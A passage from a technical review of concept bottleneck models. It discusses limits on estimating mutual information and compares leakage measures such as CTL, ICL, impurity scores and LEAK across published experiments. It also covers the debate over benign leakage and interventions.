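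The proof uses the birthday paradox. If we draw 1,000 samples from a variable with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely values, which has 100 bits of entropy, they will almost certainly all be different. If the variable has only 100 million equally likely values, or 26.6 bits, the chance of any repetition is still only about 0.5%, so the samples will nearly always all be different too. A method that certified at least 50 bits for the first variable would therefore also do so, wrongly, for the second. A discrete variable's information about anything is at most its entropy, so the limit also applies to mutual information, and binning extends it to continuous variables.

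MINE, a neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network f to maximise a lower bound on mutual information that contains the logarithm of the average of e^f. Extremely rare examples can dominate this average, and an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of being absent from N samples. McAllester and Stratos found a misapplied inequality in the proof of Belghazi and colleagues' theorem that a manageable number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate.

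The table sorts the quantities that matter for concept models.

| Quantity | Value if the encoder is deterministic and continuous | Does the log N limit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| I(M;C) for a yes-or-no concept | At most 1 bit | No |
| I(M;Y) for 200 species | At most 7.6 bits | No |
| I(Y;Ĉ∣C), leakage beyond the true concepts | At most H(Y∣C) | No |
| I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j) for soft concepts | Infinite if one determines the other, usually finite otherwise | Only if it is large |
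| I(M;X) and I(M;X∣C) | Infinite | Yes, even if noise makes them finite, when they are large |

With only 50 examples, a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on mutual information can reach at most about 18.5 bits, well above the information a bird label can contain. Label information can still be hard to estimate, because estimates remain biased when the representation has many dimensions.

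The theorem does not restrict upper bounds. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues is an upper bound on I(M;X|C), and computing it only requires averaging a divergence, which has a known formula, over pictures. So although a sample cannot certify that a variable has hundreds of bits of excess information, it can give good evidence that a noisy variable has little, which is more useful for ruling out leakage.

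McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound and estimating information as the difference between two entropies, each approximated by the log loss of a trained predictor. The estimate may be too high or too low, but in their synthetic experiments it did better than methods that maximise a lower bound. Concept researchers use much the same approach when they estimate information about a label by subtracting one classifier's log loss from another's.

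### Information that a predictor can use

So far, a predictor's failure to find information has counted as an estimation error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead make the predictor part of the definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y|M) be the lowest expected log loss that members of V can achieve when they see M, and H_V(Y) the lowest without any input. The **usable information** is

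I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M).

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that seeing M never makes the best loss worse. If V contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it gives the coefficient of determination, R², up to a scale factor. The direction of prediction matters, because a family may predict Y well from M but predict M badly from Y.

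Xu and colleagues motivate usable information with the example of intercepted messages. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read it. Decrypting the message makes it more useful but cannot increase that mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. Usable information can violate that inequality. Let A and B be independent fair bits and let the label be A XOR B. The pair (A, B) has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, but the best logistic regression on A and B predicts ½ every time, so the usable information is 0. Computing A XOR B first and using the result as the regression's input raises the usable information to 1 bit, because logistic regression cannot compute XOR from A and B.

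Usable information may suit interpretability better than Shannon's measure, which fully counts a difference in the tenth decimal place of a soft concept even if no ordinary label head could exploit it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information. For example, the ordered and shuffled codes for a sprite's size both carry the full 1 bit about whether the sprite is in the larger half. A logistic regression can use all of that bit from the ordered code but only 0.03 bits from the shuffled one.

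The drawback is that every estimate depends on V, the chosen family of predictors. For leakage into the label, the natural choice is the model's own type of head. A linear head can't exploit an XOR of two excluded factors, so a score that ignores the XOR is correct for a model with that head. The same score would be misleading if someone later replaced the head with a deeper network that could decode the XOR. For estimating what a person can read from a variable, nobody has specified which family of predictors would represent a person.

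*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of usable information for single examples. It compares the log probability of the correct label with and without the input. The result can be negative. If a predictor gives the right species a probability of ½ without a variable and ¼ with it, the variable provides −1 bit of usable information for that picture. Measuring leakage this way could show which pictures the extra information helps with.

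### Leakage as the difference between two classifiers

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues test the classifier approach under controlled conditions in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C) by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together, then subtracting the second log loss from the first. Since both classifiers come from a limited family, the result is in effect an estimate of usable information. They also rescale each classifier's logits so that its confidence matches its accuracy, because overconfidence would raise the log loss.

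Their synthetic examples have d features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and they generate everything else in four steps.

1. A random projection of the first b features, plus noise, gives k logits. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities, from which they draw k yes-or-no concepts.
2. Another random projection turns the remaining d − b features into k leakage terms.
3. Each "learned" concept is the sigmoid of a sum: its projection from step 1 without the noise added there, its leakage term and separate noise. No model learns these values.
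4. A random network with one hidden layer takes the true concepts and the leakage terms and gives probabilities for five labels, from which they draw Y.

Raising b moves features out of the leakage terms and into the concepts, so the estimate should fall. The experiments used 30 values of b with 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels, averaging five runs for each setting.

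The estimates fell in nearly all settings, more steadily with more data and less noise. The fall was clearer with 2,500 features than with 500. Part of this difference may come from the design, because b had to lie between k and d − k. With k = 200 concepts and d = 500 features, b could range from 200 to 300, so the share of features that leaked went from 60% to 40%. With 2,500 features it went from 92% to 8%, and this wider range should produce a clearer trend with any reasonable estimator.

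Leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck has more potential for leakage, while a wider one can encode the true concepts more faithfully. That explanation is hard to apply when the learned concepts come from a formula, since no model determines what they encode. Another possibility is that with 200 concepts, the second classifier has 400 inputs instead of 100 and detects less of the information present.

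Makonnen and colleagues compared three types of classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, gave the steadiest downward trend and rarely produced a negative estimate. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise, probably because it was too small for the more complex relationships. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, did worst. Their estimates were often negative and barely changed with the amount of leakage, which Makonnen and colleagues attribute to overfitting and poor probability estimates. They don't explain why XGBoost did better, but a likely reason is that its classifiers normally minimise log loss directly, which is the quantity the measure needs.

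True leakage cannot be negative, but the estimate is negative whenever the extra inputs hurt the second classifier more than they help it. If the lowest possible losses are 1.5 and 1.4 bits and the classifiers reach 1.55 and 1.70, the estimate, which is the first loss minus the second, is −0.15 bits instead of 0.1. A poor first classifier raises the estimate and can make leakage appear where there is none. This error is harder to detect because the estimate is not an impossible value. All the negative estimates came from settings with 500 features. Makonnen and colleagues propose investigating a single combined estimator, which might keep the second loss from exceeding the first.

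The experiment tests only whether estimates move in the right direction. It can't test their size, because the true value of I(Y;Ĉ|C) is unknown even in the synthetic data, so an estimator that always found half of the leakage would pass. In a preliminary check on real concept bottleneck models, trained jointly on 10,000 synthetic examples with soft concepts, the estimate fell as the weight λ on the concept loss rose, for every number of concepts tested. To give the measure an upper limit, the paper suggests dividing by I(Y;X|C), all the information about Y that the input could add to the true concepts. This requires a third classifier, trained on the input, whose errors also affect the score.

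## What leakage scores show in trained models

Nobody knows the true amount of leakage in a trained model, so researchers test a leakage score by comparing it with another sign of leakage. Parisini and colleagues used the accuracy a model loses when someone corrects its concepts. They tested whether this loss correlates with their two scores, which measure a learned concept's excess information about the label (CTL) and about the other concepts (ICL).

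### Correcting the concepts as a yardstick

The yardstick compares two label heads of the same form:

intervention loss = accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true concepts.

A head that is too simple for the task lowers both terms, so their difference should reflect only what the model's head learned to rely on in its concepts.

The experiments used five datasets. TabularToy is based on a task from Mahinpei and colleagues, which is to predict from the signs of three random numbers whether at least two are positive. The versions of dSprites and Shapes3D had five and six yes-or-no concepts, respectively. CUB contains bird photographs, and HAM10K provided 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 visual features, each labeled benign or malignant. The three synthetic datasets each had one version with strongly correlated concepts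 and one with weakly correlated or uncorrelated concepts, which made eight settings in all.

Parisini and colleagues first picked pairs of models that looked the same by ordinary measures but differed in intervention loss. As before, λ is the weight on the concept loss.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
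| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapes3D | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The model in the last row already had every concept right, so the corrections only replaced its soft values with exact 0s and 1s. Label accuracy still fell from 100% to about 33%, so the head must have depended on the exact soft values. CTL and ICL ranked all three pairs correctly, but λ and the type of concept value would have been enough to produce the same ranking.

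The broader test covered at least 60 soft and logit models in most settings, with six to nine values of λ. The table gives the correlation of each score with the intervention loss. The last column shows an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score.

| Setting | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak correlation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strong correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
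| dSprites, no correlation | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strong correlation | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, no correlation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strong correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlations were stronger than the older score's in all eight settings, and all eight were statistically significant. ICL's were significant in five settings and the older score's in three. ICL did slightly worse than the older score in three settings, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform it. The correlations are also partly due to λ, because weak concept supervision increases both leakage and the intervention loss. Any score that responds to λ would therefore show some correlation across these models.

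In another check, CTL and ICL stayed near zero for hard models, which cannot leak under the paper's definition. This is weaker support than it seems, because a hard variable with a few errors usually reveals less about the label than the true concept does, and CTL counts a negative difference as zero.

Performance under intervention is itself only a proxy for leakage. It measures whether the head *uses* extra information, while CTL measures whether the variable *contains* it, so the two can disagree and both be right. Parisini and colleagues regard a poor result under intervention as proof of leakage and a good result as inconclusive. But in logit models, a poor result isn't always proof, because the result depends on which numbers stand for "yes" and "no". Suppose a leak-free head on TabularToy learned from logits near −5 and 5, and answers "yes" when their sum is positive. If a user enters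 0s and 1s instead, one positive concept is enough to make the sum positive, and the head is wrong whenever exactly one concept is present. That happens in 31% of examples, close to the reported loss of 0.301. The match may be a coincidence, since one logit model on dSprites lost nothing, which would be surprising if the corrections were badly scaled. Still, the example shows that a large loss can arise without any leakage.

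### The impurity scores

The Oracle Impurity Score and the Niche Impurity Score come from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). To compute the oracle score for k concepts, researchers train a small network to predict each true concept j from each learned concept i and record its AUC, π_ij. They do the same with the true concepts as inputs, which gives a baseline for natural correlations. The score is the overall size of the difference:

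OIS = (2/k) · √( Σ_ij [π_ij(learned) − π_ij(true)]² ).

For example, take two independent concepts. If the learned variable for the first predicts the second with an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and everything else matches the baseline, the score is (2/2) · 0.25 = 0.25.

Parisini and colleagues found that the score was clearly above zero in hard models, often as high as in models with substantial leakage. They also found that it varied too much between repeated evaluations of the same model to separate the matched pairs. They attribute this variation to randomness in training the networks, of which CUB needs 112 · 111 = 12,432. The formula itself probably inflates the score, because squaring the differences prevents errors from cancelling. If every AUC is off by 0.05, some too high and some too low, a model with no leakage scores 0.10. The score also rises when a variable predicts other concepts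 *worse* than it should. Because the score measures only information about other concepts, it can miss leakage about the label.

For each concept, the niche score sets aside the learned variables most related to that concept (its niche) and measures how well the remaining variables jointly predict it. The score is the AUC averaged over all concepts and all cut-offs for the niche, so ½ means the remaining variables predict the concepts no better than chance. It isn't compared with a baseline from the true concepts, so even faithful variables score above ½ when the concepts are correlated. In the matched pairs, the score tended to be *lower* for the models with more leakage.

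Other results are mixed. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that on most datasets, methods with a better oracle score also did better on a separate measure of robustness. But Raman and colleagues found that neither impurity score detected a problem in models whose concept predictions responded to the wrong part of the image. CTL and ICL could also fail to detect this, because they too are computed only on unaltered images. This criticism affects work that still depends on the older scores. For example, Galliamov and colleagues used them in 2026 to support their claim that compressing the concept layer reduces leakage, so that claim is less secure than their accuracy results.

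### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues then used CTL and ICL to compare models that differed in one respect at a time.

**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off before reaching zero. Training often became worse once λ exceeded about 10. On TabularToy, only three of five runs reached 90% label accuracy at each of the three highest λ settings, and leakage in the soft Shapes3D models rose again. Increasing λ therefore helps only within a range, and the leakage scores can be used to find that range.

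**Over-expressive concept values.** With yes-or-no annotations, logit and soft models leaked about equally at low λ. Raising λ reduced leakage less in logit models, and their minimum leakage was higher.

**Missing concepts.** The team removed one of three concepts from TabularToy, two of five from dSprites, two of six from Shapes3D, 90 of 112 from CUB and 8 of 18 from HAM10K. The remaining true concepts predicted the label with 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for the full sets. Leakage was higher with the reduced set in 14 of 15 comparisons (five datasets at three levels of λ). At low λ, the models predicted the label about as well as they had with all the concepts, so their variables must have supplied the missing information. At high λ, label accuracy fell.

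**A head too simple for the task.** A linear head can only add up weighted concepts. Parisini and colleagues added interactions between concepts to the three synthetic tasks and kept the head linear, and leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. The extra information apparently made up for the calculation the head could not do. The TabularToy part of this evidence is doubtful, though. The new label is "yes" if

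C₁ + C₂ + C₃ − C₁C₂ ≥ 2,

which holds exactly when the third concept is present along with at least one of the others. A linear head can compute that: C₁ + C₂ + 2C₃ is at least 3 in those cases and at most 2 in all others. Yet the paper reports only 68.7% accuracy for a linear head trained on the true concepts. Either the printed formula is not the one they used, or the head did not finish learning. The dSprites and Shapes3D results, where linear heads reached 81% and 86%, do not have this particular problem.

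Missing concepts and an inadequate head produce similar scores, so a designer cannot tell from a high CTL which to fix. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the model. If a flexible head succeeds where a linear one fails, the concepts are sufficient and the linear head is the problem. If no head succeeds, concepts are probably missing.

### Concept embedding models

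Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept far more room than a logit does. For every image, the encoder produces two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability ĉ that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

w = ĉ · v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · v⁻

for each concept. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, each vector had 16 numbers. To correct a concept, a user sets ĉ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the model practises this by replacing each ĉ with the true value at a set rate.

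The concept loss applies only to ĉ, so the vectors can carry anything else about the image. This remains true after a correction, because the encoder computed both vectors from that image. In an ordinary soft model, by contrast, a correction replaces the learned value with 0 or 1.

Parisini and colleagues measured how much of the label's entropy each vector w accounts for and compared the result across models. They did not subtract the information in the true concepts, because estimates for vectors and single numbers are not comparable. Models whose vectors had more information about the label predicted it more accurately, while concept accuracy showed no such relation to label accuracy. They also cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of the concepts on CUB left the label accuracy of these models essentially unchanged.

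More surprisingly, as λ and the rate of practice corrections rose, each vector became more informative about its own concept but also about the others. No setting increased the first without also increasing the second. Meanwhile, CTL and ICL for the *probabilities* fell, as they do in ordinary models. Someone who checked only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that stronger supervision had reduced leakage, when the information had moved into the vectors that the head uses.

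Without a baseline, some of the increase could be something other than leakage, because a vector that captures its own concept better will also predict correlated concepts better. This effect cannot explain much of the increase on the weakly correlated version of TabularToy, where two true concepts share only about 0.02 bits. Even there, the vectors for one concept clustered clearly by the values of the other two. The estimator may also contribute, since it detects information more easily when clusters are well separated.

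Practising corrections can also produce what Parisini and colleagues call **alignment leakage**. When an image contains the concept, v⁺ is the aligned vector and v⁻ the unaligned one. When the concept is absent, the roles are reversed. A correction always selects the aligned vector, so training rewards the model for putting more information about the label in that vector. The alignment leakage score is the sum of the label information in the aligned vectors, as a share of the label's entropy, minus the same sum for the unaligned vectors. It lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value indicates alignment leakage.

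The score was clearly above zero on TabularToy and CUB, particularly with high λ and frequent practice corrections, but not on dSprites, Shapes3D or HAM10K. Where leakage occurs, correcting a concept improves the prediction partly by giving the head a more informative vector, and a user could mistake the improvement for evidence that the head bases its prediction on the concept.

This is why intervention loss fails as a measure of leakage in concept embedding models. It can be zero despite heavy leakage, because the selected vector still supplies the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means their vector measures lack the independent check that CTL and ICL have for ordinary models.

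### When the score and the prediction come apart

A benchmark with a known labelling rule provides independent evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, which differ in features such as head, mouth and foot shape. In one experiment, the concept list named the six kinds of feet that appeared in training. The test robots had ten kinds, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described.

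They computed CTL and ICL for four architectures, with one training run each. They also introduced a simple test of whether the head uses extra information. They "correct" a model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This doesn't change any answers, so any fall in accuracy must come from discarding whatever else the concept's value or vector contained. The last column gives the average change for the robots selected for correction.

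| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM (concepts as Gaussian variables) | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

A leakage score describes a model's concept variables, so it is relevant to explaining a prediction only if the model uses those variables to make it. ECBM has almost no leakage by either score, but before any intervention it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept variables have so little leakage because the predicted label does not depend on them, and an explanation in terms of those concepts would be badly misleading. By contrast, the ordinary bottleneck's probabilities contain some extra information about the label, but rounding them made no difference,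 which indicates that its head uses only the yes-or-no answers.

Information can also be present in a form the head cannot use, as in the concept embedding model. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a probe trained on the vectors of similar robots could distinguish pointed from flat feet with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The model's head had also learned only from familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

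The own-answers test was most revealing for models without human annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues trained label-free bottlenecks, which score concepts with the image-and-text model CLIP, on three automatically produced sets of concepts. Correcting these models with the true values lowered accuracy by 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points, and correcting them with their own answers lowered it by 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points, so nearly all the loss came from discarding the original scores. Part of that loss may be an effect of scale, because the test replaces each score with an extreme one, the 5th or 95th percentile. The test also counts genuine uncertainty about a concept as extra information.

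The contrast between human and automatic annotation also appeared on photographs. In a single run on 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human annotations, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free model. On a set of skin images, corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a model with clinicians' annotations. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and recovered to 68.8% after all seven.

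### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage in such models another way. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ learned ones, and compare their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). Their formula simplifies to

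LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(0, F1_learned − F1_true) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1_true).

LEAK measures how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true concepts do, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The reasoning is that a few barely relevant concepts should predict the label badly, so if their learned versions predict it well, those versions must contain other information.

For each dataset, all the models used the same list of concepts. The task was to recognise one particular object in Shapes3D, the recorded gender of a celebrity in CelebA and the species in CUB.

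| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or built-in annotations | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, every model labelled by a foundation model leaked at least as much as the one with human labels, and two came close to the maximum. The order reversed on CUB, but this does not necessarily mean that automatic labels gave cleaner concepts there. Variables that predict the label worse than the true concepts get a LEAK of zero, and LaBo and LF-CBM scored only 0.25 for concept accuracy on CUB, against 0.91 for the human-labelled model. As with CTL, a low score may indicate either a clean concept or a poor one, so it should be read alongside a measure of concept accuracy. VLG-CBM's concepts on CUB are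 more likely to be clean than those of LaBo and LF-CBM, because it had a concept accuracy of 0.79 and a LEAK of 0.02.

LEAK also depends on linear classifiers, so it can miss information that only a nonlinear one could extract, as Debole and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike CTL, it can detect some leakage that no single variable reveals.

### Later uses of the scores

Other researchers have begun to report CTL and ICL as a routine check. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a set of models trained to differ in their concept predictions, which raised the concern that they differed only in how they leaked. On the animal photographs of AwA2, their mean CTL was 0.157, slightly below the baseline's 0.184. This is compatible with Almudévar and colleagues' earlier finding of hardly any excess information about unlisted attributes on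 AwA2, because CTL compares each variable only with its own concept and so also counts information about other listed concepts. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a severe lung condition, CTL did not differ materially between the models.

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) used CTL as one of five tests for concept models with annotations. They found more leakage with soft concepts than with hard ones, and less in models with higher concept accuracy, but hard models often predicted the label less well and were difficult to train. They also proposed a purity score that works like the mutual information gap but uses the variation of information, H(C|M) + H(M|C), to measure how well a variable matches a concept. This sum is zero only if each determines the other, and its second term penalises anything extra in the variable.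 A single variable that stores two factors, which gets a perfect mutual information gap, would get a purity of zero when the other variable is constant. The added XOR variable in (G₁, G₂, G₁ XOR G₂) would still go undetected, because it is never the best match or a close runner-up.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* is the nearest application to text. It fine-tuned CLIP's text and image encoders to sort illustrated news articles into categories, using concepts proposed by the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Label accuracy was 98.1%, close to the 98.5% achieved by a model without concepts. Concepts that the model predicted poorly had significantly higher CTL, and concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. These are correlations within one kind of jointly trained model, and the concept values treated as true were similarity scores from other models, not human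 judgements. CTL here therefore measures information beyond what those models assigned to a concept, and what they assigned may differ from what a reader would understand by the concept's name.

The same difficulty is greater for features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models, because these features are named after training and usually have no annotated concept whose information could serve as the baseline. For concept models without annotations, Alshami and colleagues leave CTL out of their tests and instead check whether a feature responds to similar-looking parts of different images. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing label-free methods on annotated datasets, with the annotated concepts imposed as the bottleneck. For language models, that would require texts in which people had marked the concepts the features are supposed to represent.

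## When the concepts are incomplete

A list of concepts is **complete** for a label if the picture has nothing to add about the label once the concepts are known, so that I(Y;X|C) = 0. Suppose that a sprite is equally likely to be a square or a heart and equally likely to be in any of four corners, and that the label follows this rule:

| | Bottom left | Bottom right | Top left | Top right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
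| Square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shape and position together determine the label, so a model that uses both can be right every time. The best predictor that uses only shape outputs 1 for hearts and 0 for squares, and is right 75% of the time. Shape provides 0.189 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the label, and the picture could provide the other 0.811 bits.

If shape is the only annotated concept, a model without leakage cannot do better than 75%. The designer can accept this, let the shape variable leak, or add an unnamed variable that stores the corner. A leaky shape variable could be 0.2 for a square at the top right, 0.1 for any other square, 0.8 for a heart at the bottom left, and 0.9 for any other heart. It would still identify the shape every time, and a flexible head could use it to predict every label. However, correcting the shape by setting this variable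 to 0 or 1 would erase the information about position, whereas a separate variable would keep it.

Barbiero and colleagues require the concepts to be complete in any model whose reasoning people will check through them. Their formula requires I(Y;X_j|C) = 0 for each input feature separately, which is weaker than the condition above. If the label were the XOR of two random pixels, every pixel would pass this test even if the concepts explained nothing about the label.

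In the usual version of CUB, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. This makes the concepts complete by construction, so experiments on this version don't show the effects of incompleteness. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal elsewhere, because annotation is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Taking concepts from foundation models doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

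### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). If the cancer has spread, the right treatment also depends on the rest of the body, which these concepts do not describe. The model may then learn to store signs of the spread in its concept variables, but only if the image contains them. If the image gives no information about the right treatment beyond what the concepts give, I(Y;X|C) is zero and leakage can't improve the recommendation, even if the treatment depends heavily on facts outside the image.

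The case against leakage has three premises:

1. *Interventions become unpredictable.* A doctor who corrects the grade also changes whatever else the variable contained, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.
2. *The user cannot reconstruct the reasoning.* The recommendation depends partly on metastases, but the explanation mentions only the grade.
3. *The model may fail when conditions change.* Suppose the apparent sign of metastases is really a stain used by a hospital that treats advanced cases. The model would then give bad advice at other hospitals.

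Parisini and colleagues conclude that a leaky concept model is not interpretable and may be unsafe. When concepts are missing and nobody can annotate more, they advise designers to treat the task as unsuited to a concept-based approach with the available data.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the conclusion but not every premise. Leakage can make interventions unpredictable but need not, because several leaky models respond well to corrections. On reasoning, the paper argues that critics rarely define interpretability precisely enough to test the claim, and that an explanation covering some of the reasons is still useful. It accepts the worry about changed conditions as legitimate, but treats it as a general weakness of neural networks, including those without concepts.

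The positive proposal is that designers should encourage **benign leakage**. Divide the representation of each concept into a part C̄_i, which a correction changes, and a residual R_i, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals together supply everything about the label that the concepts leave out.
- *Localisation*: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_-i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_-i). The part that a correction changes is as informative about the label as the true concept is, given the other variables on each side.

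This sufficiency concerns the label, unlike the earlier condition of the same name, which concerned a single concept.

The localisation formula is an imperfect test because it can reject a good design and accept a bad one. In the sprite example, the cleanest possible design stores the shape in C̄ and the corner in R. It satisfies sufficiency, with 0.811 bits on both sides, but it fails localisation because shape provides 0.5 bits about the label when the corner is known and only 0.189 bits when it isn't. Now suppose the label is whether the shape "matches" the horizontal position (a heart on the right or a square on the left). A residual that stores the label satisfies both conditions, since it supplies the missing 1 bit and shape adds 0 bits on both sides of the localisation formula. Yet the head could then ignore the named concept completely. The formula works as intended only if a concept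 provides the same amount of information about the label whether or not the omitted factors are known.

### Training with every concept corrected

To obtain benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It is the label loss after someone has set all the concepts to their true values:

L_int = E[−log P(Y | true concepts, residuals)].

The lowest value the head can achieve for this term is H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The data fix H(Y|C), so training can reduce this minimum only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals, as sufficiency requires. In the sprite example, the minimum falls from 0.811 bits to 0 when the residual supplies the missing information. The argument assumes that the head is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that correcting concepts leaves the residuals unchanged. In an ordinary soft model, correcting all the concepts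 replaces everything the head receives, so there is no residual and the term only trains the head on true concepts.

L_int does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where corrections put it is simpler than learning a second copy. In an experiment that supports this, an ordinary network received no concept loss, but during training the true values of 22 concepts replaced the outputs of 22 chosen neurons whenever L_int was computed. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's predictions.

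The main experiments used an incomplete version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. Concept embedding models trained with corrections responded well to them, as did hybrid models with a small residual (the unlabelled variables a hybrid adds to the concept layer). Joint logit models, hybrids with a large residual, and embedding models trained without corrections barely improved or got worse. With all 112 concepts, every type improved under correction, though some only slightly. Leakage and missing concepts therefore matter in combination, and how much they matter depends on the model's design and training.

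Adding L_int made the unresponsive models respond to corrections. A hybrid with 500 unlabelled variables identified 73.3% of the birds before any correction, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with no residual. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each linear head for a species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random seeds. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01.

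The weight comparison shows that the two heads use the named concepts in a similar way, but not how much the hybrid's predictions depend on everything else. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, five weights of 1 can change a species' score by at most 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 can change it by 25. The residual variables have no fixed scale either, so a small weight may multiply a large value. The hybrid was right about at least a quarter of the birds that the independent model got wrong, and the 22 concepts are unlikely to explain those successes.

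Results on four other datasets were similar, with two qualifications. On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts, ordinary soft models trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy by erasing the leaked information. This illustrates the first premise of the case against leakage. SUN, a collection of scene photographs, has 717 classes and only about 20 images of each, so Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the residual variables during training to stop the model from memorising images.

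### Correcting only some of the concepts

Users rarely correct every concept, and L_int does not measure what happens when they correct only some. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) examines this case. It first proves that a correction can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

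Their proof uses a concept C and an omitted factor U, both fair bits, with Y = C + bU for some number b above 1, for example b = 10.

1. The encoder gets the concept wrong 1% of the time. Call its answer Ĉ.
2. The residual stores Z = Ĉ XOR U.
3. The head recovers U as Ĉ XOR Z and predicts Ĉ + 10U. When Ĉ is wrong, the prediction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 0.01.
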